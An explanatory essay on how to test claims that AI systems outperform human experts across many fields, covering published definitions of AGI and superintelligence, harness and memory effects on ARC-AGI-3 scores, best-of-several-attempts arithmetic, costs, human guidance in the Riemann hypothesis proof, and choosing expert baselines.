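# How to test a claim that AI outperforms experts across many fields

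## What a claim of broad superiority leaves unsaid

A broad superiority claim is a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms human experts across many fields, rather than at one task. Companies make such claims when they launch products, and legislators have begun to write them into bills to identify the systems they want to study or ban. Some people use the term "superhuman" AI, while others speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work, or superintelligence, which usually means one far beyond that.

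Claims about one task are fairly easy to check. Games against the strongest players show whether a chess program is better than they are. No equivalent contest covers medicine, law and mathematics together, so anyone who wants to check a claim about all three has to design one.

A claim that AI outperforms experts is based on test results. A model is the trained program, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. A score is the model's result on the benchmark, often the percentage of tasks done correctly. A score of 80% does not show that the model outperforms anyone until people have done the same tasks. Their score is the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), advises testers to collect this baseline under the same conditions as the model's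 score, with the same instructions, response format and tools. A domain is a field of work or knowledge, such as radiology or contract law, for which testers calculate a separate result before combining results across fields.

Even a good score against a good baseline supports only a narrow conclusion. The AI evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson made a similar point in September 2026, after OpenAI's president had suggested that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, opened an "AGI era". She told Information Age, an Australian technology news outlet, that a high benchmark score establishes strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

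### The published wordings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the most demanding definitions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "The best human brains" could mean the best specialist in each field or a few people who are outstanding all round, and the specialists are much harder to beat. Bostrom leaves open how the intellect is built, so an ensemble of networked computers would qualify. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than one brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

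OpenAI set a different standard in its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is now with "humans" rather than the best brains, and it covers only the fields somebody pays for. Johnson objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions. The word "most" is also ambiguous. It could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill, and a system could pass by one measure and fail by another. OpenAI has also used a second definition, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which doesn't mention work: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in reply which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools.

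In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace such phrases with a scale that ranks systems by percentile against adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms every human. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks.

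Two American bills turn the idea into a legal category. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It went to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. The bill would create a federal testing programme. Under its definition, a superintelligence must be able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that outperformed every expert but lacked either of the other two traits would therefore fall outside the definition.

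The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would outlaw artificial superintelligence, but the wording used to define it changed within a month. Sanders's office announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill later that month, their press release, carried by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*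 (2026), shortened this to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning domains.

In all of these versions, a system can instead meet the definition by being capable of disempowering humanity, which requires no comparison with human performance. The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, pointed out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). One of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research. A court might therefore never have to decide whether a system surpasses people in most domains.

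| Wording | Required result | Compared with | Breadth | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" | How much is "much"; which fields may fail |
| OpenAI, charter | "outperform" | "humans" | "most economically valuable work" | Which humans; how to count work |
| Morris and colleagues, Expert level | 90th percentile or higher | Adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | The task list; the exact share; tools for the humans |
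| 2025 bill | "match or exceed" | "human cognitive performance" | "most domains or tasks" | Which humans; domains or tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | "match or exceed" | "human cognitive performance" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Which humans; how broad a range |
| Sanders and Casar's later release | "exceeds" | "human cognitive performance" | "most domains" | Which humans; which domains |

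### How small words change the test

"Match" and "exceed" set different standards. A system that ties with people in every domain satisfies the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill but not the later release. The two words also require different evidence. To show that a system matches people, a tester must rule out that it is worse by more than some small amount. To show that it exceeds them, the tester must decide the smallest lead that counts, called the superiority margin, and show that the system's lead is at least that large. Bostrom's "much" implies a large margin, but the charter's "outperform" sets none, so a lead of a tenth of a percentage point would satisfy it.

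In some domains, nothing can outperform a good human. A superintelligence could only draw at tic-tac-toe against a human who plays perfectly, for example. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, therefore requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or "optimal", meaning that no better performance is possible. Without such a clause, a claim that AI exceeds experts in every domain is false if experts already perform optimally in any of them.

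The words "most" and "all" cause more confusion because they can apply to several things. In a test of 20 domains, a system has to win only 11 to win most of them, but winning 19 is not enough to win all. Yudkowsky also describes a "weakly superhuman" grade within a single domain, where the words apply to people and occasions: better than all the humans most of the time, and better than most of the humans all of the time. A claim about "most" can mean most domains, most experts or most attempts, so a reader should ask which.

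The 2025 bill and the Sanders–Casar summary both use the phrase "domains or tasks", which also leaves unclear which of the two to count. If a test has 900 programming tasks, 50 in nursing and 50 in law, a system that wins all the programming tasks and loses the rest has won 90% of the tasks but only one of the three domains.

Even careful authors have trouble specifying how many tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues write that a system falls short of a level if testers find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. They also write that a system can count as having the level for practical purposes if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark. They decline to specify an exact percentage, though they expect it to be very high, probably below 100. These are three different rules, and whether a system that passes 70% of the tasks reaches the level depends on which one the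 tester applies. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected that Morris and colleagues' scale treats generality as either "narrow" or "general" and proposed five levels of breadth instead.

A claim that AI outperforms humans can also leave unclear which humans are meant. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These are reasonable choices for measuring general ability but a weak basis for a claim about experts. If one adult in a thousand reads chest scans for a living, a system that beats 99% of adults at reading them may still be worse than every professional. Burnell and colleagues also caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability,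 so even a 99th-percentile result in every faculty they measure would need further scrutiny.

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify how far a system must outperform humans, so readers supply a threshold themselves. Morris and colleagues place its definition nearest to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But in ordinary English, a system slightly better than the median worker at most paid work would also "outperform humans."

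### Four choices and a template

Before anyone can score the AI in any domain, someone has to decide what the system under test is: a model alone, a model inside a harness (the software that manages its memory, tools, prompts and repeated attempts), or a workflow in which several models, and possibly people, produce the result together. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" appears to exclude workflows that rely heavily on people. The 2025 bill and the Sanders–Casar summary are broader in one respect. They include AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed capabilities, so testing the product as sold would not be enough. Neither text gives a measure of "easily".

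The second column needs a comparator, the person or group the system must outperform. Defining the comparator means specifying their level of skill, whether they work alone, and what tools and time they get. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative if real drivers have them.

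Comparing AI and expert scores domain by domain gives perhaps 20 differences, some positive and some negative. They give no overall verdict until an aggregation rule combines them, for example by requiring the AI to win in every domain, in a majority of domains, or on a weighted average. The list of domains is part of this choice, since dropping two domains where the AI does poorly can change the verdict just as changing the rule can.

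Overall scores may hide severe failures, which are errors that do far more harm than just failing the task. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 medical cases and doctors make 30. The system is more accurate, but if two of its errors would have killed the patient and none of the doctors' would have, many people would refuse to call it superior. A test therefore needs a definition of severe failures and a rule for counting them.

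None of the wordings in the table has such a rule. Morris and colleagues come closest when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 no higher than "Expert", partly because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. But that judgement covers only one product, and a malformed hand is a harmless error. They also discuss a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that at least addresses the subject, since it requires reliability comparable to a human's or better.

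One sentence can carry all four choices:

> [System under test], with [tools, time and budget], outperforms [comparator, with their tools and time] by at least [superiority margin] under [aggregation rule] over [listed domains], with no more than [limit] severe failures, defined as [definition].

With invented details, the template might read: "Model M in harness H, with web search and two hours per task, outperforms the median licensed practitioner, working alone with the same search tools and time, by at least five percentage points in at least 16 of the 20 listed domains, with no more than one severe failure per 1,000 tasks, defined as an error that would probably cause death or permanent injury." This is clumsier than "smarter than humans", but a tester can find it to be false. The charter's definition would leave most of the template's brackets empty.

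### Why the choices must come before the results

Suppose a test covers ten domains. The system beats the median expert in seven, ties in one and loses in two. It beats the best expert in two domains, and it once recommends a lethal dose of a drug. An enthusiast can truthfully report that the system matches or exceeds typical experts in most domains. A sceptic with the same data can also truthfully report that it fails to beat the best experts in eight of the ten domains and recommended a dose that would have killed someone. The two are answering different questions, which they chose after seeing the results.

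The more versions a claim has, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. Two descriptions of the system, three comparators, three aggregation rules and two ways of counting failures give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions. Suppose the system has no real advantage and each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶). They would share much of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but a claimant who can pick the version after seeing the results still has a much better than 5% chance of finding one that passes. A sceptic looking for a version that fails has the same advantage.

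*A Definition of AGI* describes AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost", with criteria that shift as AI masters tasks once thought to need human intelligence. Sometimes the change is justified because a benchmark turned out to measure less than people had hoped. To keep the criteria fixed during a test, the tester can write down the full claim, with a date, before the system attempts the first task. A tester may list several versions in advance and report on all of them. Anyone who changes the comparator or drops a domain after seeing the scores has made a new claim, which needs to be tested on new tasks.

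## Deciding what counts as the AI system

The template begins with the system under test, and a tester can choose among three kinds of system.

The narrowest definition of the AI system is a model with a plain interface. Software passes the task to the model, returns its answer, and does as little else as possible. Every model gets the same instructions and the same memory. A good result supports the claim that the model itself does better than other models, or than people, without help built for the task.

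A tester can also examine a model in a harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what the harness controls in one benchmark of simple video games: whether the model sees a picture, a grid of symbols or a summary of the objects; what it carries over from earlier turns; which tools it has; how it organises its planning; and how many times it is called at each step. The benchmark fixes none of this. A good result supports a claim about the model and harness together, so the claim has to name the harness.

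The widest unit that can count as the AI system is a workflow. If people take part in it, a good result supports the claim that experts with AI outperform experts without it. Finding out how well the AI would do without those people requires a separate test.

The line between a model and a harness can also change over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside software applied to a model, and OpenAI later built it into the model o1. The line can also be hard to see from outside. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the video game benchmark, points out in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a company may run its own tools behind the interface outsiders use to reach the model. So "the model alone" usually means whatever the company serves under that name.

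### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the player took, then squaring the result. The baseline comes from members of the public who played the same games, and later levels count for more. A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level.

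In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish. It used two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
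|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what they keep in memory. The Standard harness keeps a plain-text history of what the game showed and what the model wrote in its visible replies. It discards the reasoning behind those replies, and when the history gets too long, it drops the oldest turns. The model can write notes in its replies, but it has to keep repeating them or they disappear with the old turns. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features. It sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request and replaces old turns with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

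The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to 80 at low. Scores in the Standard harness vary widely with the reasoning setting, from 17.5% to 62.7%, and don't rise steadily with effort. In the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on the game-and-setting pairs solved in both harnesses.

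OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published it in July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and switched on compaction, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, since a rise of 55 points in an unchanged harness has to come mostly from the model.

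The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those scores come from different harnesses, sets of games and reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the testing window for Opus 5 was short and that the model was run only at high effort.

### Why memory mattered so much

OpenAI's explanation is that Sol had to work out each game again after every move. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

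*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when lost memory does harm. In short artificial episodes, a model received a fact early on and later had to pick it from ten options. With the full history available, a small OpenAI model was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it was right in 15, about what guessing would produce. A small Anthropic model, also with old turns dropped, was right in all 200 with lookup and in none without it. The rules of an unfamiliar game are like a fact the model can't look up. Once the harness has dropped them, the model has to rediscover them through play, which uses up actions and therefore lowers its score.

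Lencevicius also changed the Standard harness one step at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The mean score was 9 in the Standard harness and 72 in the Provider Adapter. Replacing dropped turns with summaries raised the mean from 9 to 63, without returning any of the model's old reasoning. It fell to 36 when Lencevicius then removed the sentence inviting the model to take notes, so that sentence may account for 27 points. These estimates are rough, because these were games with a large known gap and each combination counted only one run. Two runs of the same set-up on the same game scored 58 and 18.

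### A common interface or the product as sold

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how well a model handles problems nobody prepared it for, but a harness can contain that preparation. To show this, ARC Prize released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested these on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses are not a valid way to measure progress towards general intelligence, and sets out a common prompt for every model, with no added tools.

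OpenAI replies that any test of a model also tests its settings. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. ARC Prize's harness removed that reasoning, so the low score came from a configuration unlike the one most customers use.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he found tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy is now to report the two harnesses separately. However, the overview in ARC Prize's *Results* shows one figure per model and doesn't name the harness,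 so readers can't use that list alone to compare its latest entries, such as 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, with older ones.

The case for a common interface is stronger when ranking models, though a shared rule can still handicap one model more than another. OpenAI's argument is stronger for a comparison with human experts, because people remember what they worked out a minute ago, and a test that prevented this would measure their skill poorly. Chollet's line also works well for a claim of broad superiority. The harness may use any general feature available to customers, provided that the tester fixes the harness in advance and uses it in every domain. If the claim is about "the model", the plain-interface result should appear beside it.

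### Taking the best of several attempts

Even when a system is carefully described, the test can end up measuring a different one. This happens most often when testers let the system try each task several times and count only the best result.

Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

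| Chance on one attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | 97% |
| 60% | 84% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

An expert who solves 80% of the tasks on the first try beats a system that solves 60%, but can lose if the system gets four tries. A fair test would have to give people the same number of tries. This matters especially when the system is compared with a team.

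Real tasks differ in difficulty, which shrinks the gain from extra attempts. If the system has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, its average is 60%, but its best-of-four score is 88% rather than 97%. If it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, there is no gain.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate a single-attempt average from a multi-attempt score. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's launch figures for Astra included 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If the attempts at each task were independent, the single-attempt average could be as low as 70%, since 1 − 0.3⁴ is about 99.2%. It would be higher if the tasks varied in difficulty. The published figure is compatible with any single-attempt average from 70% to 99.2%, so an expert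 who solves 85% of the tasks might be ahead of Astra or behind it.

Whether it is legitimate to score an AI on the best of *k* attempts depends on how the best one is picked. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject every failed attempt automatically, so the checker is part of the harness and a customer would get the same benefit. In medical diagnosis, four attempts may give four different answers, with nothing to show which is right. If the tester picks the correct one from the answer key, the score describes a system no patient could use. If a single attempt is right 60% of the time, an attempt picked at random from the four is also right 60% of the time. If a doctor picks, the test measures the AI and the doctor together.

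Choosing the best complete run inflates a score less. On 100 equally hard tasks, a system with a 60% chance on each will vary by about five points from run to run (one standard deviation), and the best of four runs will average about 65%. A system that only matches experts could therefore appear to beat them by five points. This selection can also happen gradually. TNW reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. TNW also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publication. One of the new figures, for GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested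 that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

### Changing the harness or the model between domains

A developer who writes separate instructions for radiology, contract law and tax has built three systems. A claim that "the system" beats experts in all three fields would rest partly on how much the developer knew about each field and how long they spent on it. ARC Prize's experiment with hand-built harnesses shows how badly such work can transfer, even between games in one benchmark.

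Harnesses that adapt without human help are a harder case. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games to compare a fixed harness with ones that let the system revise its memory, or its skills and tools as well, while it plays. The fixed version helps separate the gain from changing the harness from the gain from more computing and more tries. Every game starts with the same prompt, tools, model and reasoning setting, and letting the harness change brought clear benefits. This adaptation can fairly count as the system's own performance, because no person tailored the starting point to a particular game. The tester should still publish the fixed version.

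Claims can also combine results from several models. Suppose model A beats experts in 11 of 20 domains and model B in 10, with four domains in common. Someone could write that AI now outperforms experts in 17 of the 20, although neither model does so in more than 11. Combining results from different versions of one company's model creates the same problem. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on banking support and scientific programming. Taking the better result on each task would describe a level of performance that neither version achieved.

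A company can legitimately combine results from several models by building a router, software that reads each task and sends it to one of them. The router has to choose before anyone knows which model did better, so its wrong choices count against the system. The claim is then about a workflow rather than a single model.

### Limits on cost and time

A claim that AI outperforms experts is hard to refute if it doesn't specify a budget. Testers can buy more reasoning, more attempts and more models working side by side, so if a system fails, its defenders can always say it needed a larger budget.

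Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that ARC Prize paid its human testers per game attempted, before bonuses. This difference would matter a lot for a claim that Astra can replace people at the same price, but it doesn't undermine the claim that Astra can play the games well. The comparison would be more favorable to Astra if the people were specialists who charge hundreds of dollars an hour.

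Testers also have to enforce any spending limit they set. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. A tester who makes an exception should say so beside the score. Reasoning effort is not a safe proxy for cost, since the highest setting was the cheapest in the Provider Adapter. If money allows, the tester can publish scores at several budgets so readers can see whether the AI outperforms people at $5 a task or only at $500.

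Equal time limits don't ensure equal work, because AI systems can work in parallel. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*. Results under a time limit can also depend on the speed of the company's servers. In the experiment by Lencevicius, two of the four Standard runs ended because they reached a 12-hour limit, and calls to the model were several times slower in those runs than in the Provider Adapter. For AI-only systems, a limit on money or actions is often more informative than a time limit, though patients and clients do care how long they wait.

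### Whose performance is a guided proof?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate checks of all the files finished without errors. These checks establish that the theorem is proved, but not who deserves the credit.

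Alpöge has described part of how he and Claude divided the work. He built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

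He was also an unusually strong guide. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes him as a prize-winning number theorist who had called the problem his life's dream after graduating. He had an unreleased version of Claude, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, so an outsider trying to repeat the work would lack both his guidance and the model.

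The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. Others see it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines together make discoveries that neither could make alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay, because its rules predate AI.

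The evidence clearly supports a claim about the workflow, in which an expert guide and Claude together did what mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, is still under review.) To make a claim about Claude itself, we would want to know how far it gets without Alpöge and with a less gifted guide.

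An earlier episode gives a partial answer. In August, Claude produced a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, with much less human direction. A member of staff ran the session, but the sub-agent that produced the result took its instructions from another instance of Claude. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* documents that the sub-agent found the suggested route led nowhere and reached its result by one the instructions hadn't mentioned. Mathematicians examined the work afterwards. The episode is strong evidence of independent mathematical ability, but Anthropic acknowledged that Claude couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude was able to do so three months later with Alpöge guiding it. The difference may be due to his guidance, a better model or more computing.

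A test with many problems can help show how much a result depends on the expertise of the people working with the AI. Suppose mathematicians alone solve 30 of 100 problems, the AI alone solves 20, and the two together solve 60. The combination outperforms the mathematicians, but the AI alone does not. There is no correct way to divide credit for the 60 between them, but the tester can replace the mathematicians with graduate students. If the students and the AI solve 58, the mathematicians' extra expertise adds little. If they solve 25, it adds a great deal.

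People may also help before the AI starts. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes result as the work of AI agents. According to Scientific American, Alpöge's collaborator Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI sent the decisive prompt only after information about the pair's unpublished progress had reached the company. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Buckmaster's allegations about his conduct "false and inflammatory". Whatever happened in this case, knowing which of many routes is promising can save years of work, and one sentence of a prompt can convey it. A log that starts with the prompt would leave out the human work behind that sentence.

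### What to record

The tester should identify the model by a dated version, because companies update models without changing their names. Lencevicius had no dated version to cite and ran different set-ups on different days, so an unannounced update could have affected the comparison. The system's settings include the reasoning effort, the full prompt and the rule for what the harness keeps and drops. ARC Prize sets a good example for tools by leaving web search and code execution off unless the published configuration includes them.

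The record of attempts should include those the tester discarded, with the reason for each. Costs should be based on public prices, with the date of those prices, and include failed attempts. Time should be reported both as elapsed hours and as total working time across all agents. The account of human help should list who chose the problem, who suggested an approach, who corrected the system along the way and who selected the final answer, with their qualifications and hours.

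For the invented system in the template, the first brackets would then expand to something like this:

> The system is model M, version of 1 October, set to high reasoning effort. It runs as a single agent in version 2.3 of harness H, which keeps earlier reasoning and summarises old turns. It can search the web but can't execute code, and it gets the same prompt in all 20 domains. It has one attempt at each task, with a limit of two hours and $50 at public prices. Tasks are rerun only after server failures, all of which are listed. The system gets no human help after the task text.

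## Choosing the individual experts to compare with

The template needs a more specific comparator than "experts". A tester has to decide who qualifies as an expert, how to recruit them, and how high in their range of scores the system must place to count as outperforming them. Working conditions also matter, because a radiologist given ten seconds per scan and no patient history does much worse than the same radiologist in normal practice.

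### Who qualifies as an expert

Testers usually go by credentials, such as a licence, a doctorate or years in the job. Credentials are easy to check, but in some fields they are poor evidence of skill. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from A/B testing, where a company shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different groups of users to find out which works better. Fifteen practitioners who had each run such tests for at least two years predicted the results of 50 real ones. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and 49.3% of the time on the predictions they felt most confident about.

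According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition is valid if the field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Shanteau had argued in 1992 that experts do best on problems they can break into parts and check against a clear standard. People who run A/B tests get plenty of feedback, so perhaps the results follow few learnable patterns.

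If a tester judges a broad superiority claim by the number of domains the AI wins, a win over people with no real skill counts as much as a win over surgeons. For example, a system that predicted 55% of A/B tests correctly would outperform experts at something the experts can't do. Before including a domain, a tester can check whether its experts do better than chance or than untrained people. If they don't, the domain can stay on the list, but a win there is weak evidence that the AI surpasses real expertise.

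The tester can also select people by demonstrated skill, using their track record or a screening test. The screening tasks have to be different from the ones used to compare the experts with the AI. If 100 people take a test and the tester counts the top ten as the experts, part of their lead is luck, and they would probably do worse on new tasks.

### Recruiting a sample

The best way to choose experts is to draw names at random from a list of everyone who qualifies, such as a register of licensed practitioners. Even then, the people who accept may have more free time than their colleagues, or more interest in AI. ARC Prize tested people who could come to a centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday, which was convenient for its game designers but did not produce a sample representative of people in general.

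Some well-known human baselines come from a single person or an estimate. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists the human scores that benchmark builders have published. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the score of 90% for a top performer comes from one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and the score of 40% for a skilled generalist comes from one computer science PhD student. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the benchmark's creators estimated the expert score at 89.8%.

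### Median, top tenth or best in the world

The same group of people can set a low or a high bar, depending on whether a system is compared with their average score or with the best of them on each task. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, but at least two people solved each task. A system that scored 80% would have beaten the average person and still failed tasks that some people could do.

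The median expert is the natural choice for testing a claim that AI outperforms the typical expert. The median is also the easiest percentile to estimate, and one exceptional or careless person hardly affects it. The 90th percentile suits a claim about strong experts, but a small sample may not include any strong experts. If a tester recruits ten people at random, the chance that none belongs to the top tenth of the profession is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The tester needs 29 people to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 to do the same for the top 1%.

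The best living performer is harder still to recruit. Chess ratings identify the top players, but nobody knows who the world's best diagnostician is, and that person might decline to take part. Testers therefore tend to use the best person in their sample, which is a much lower standard than it sounds. If the test ranks people accurately, the best of *n* randomly chosen experts will on average be *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the profession. That is the 67th percentile for two experts, the 75th for three and the 91st for ten.

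Which experts AI is compared with can make a difference of years to when it is judged to outperform them. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models, using technical and scientific benchmarks. It estimated that AI passed experts in their own domains in May 2025 and, by extrapolating, that AI would reach top performers in about October 2027. The phrase "human experts" could mean either group, and choosing between them accounts for the whole gap of more than two years. Neither date is precise, because the strongest model in the data was GPT-5 and most of the human groups had only two to four scores.

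### A specialist in every field, or one person in all of them

Like Bostrom's "best human brains", the comparator could be a different specialist in each field or one person who takes every test. Invented scores for a system and three specialists show how much the choice matters:

| | Medicine | Law | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 45 | 30 | 55 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 88 | 25 | 51 |
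| Mathematician | 35 | 41 | 92 | 56 |
| AI system | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The system beats every individual overall by at least 24 points, but it loses to the specialist in every field by 8 to 12 points. If the tester averages the doctor's score in medicine, the lawyer's in law and the mathematician's in mathematics, the result is 90, and the system loses by 10.

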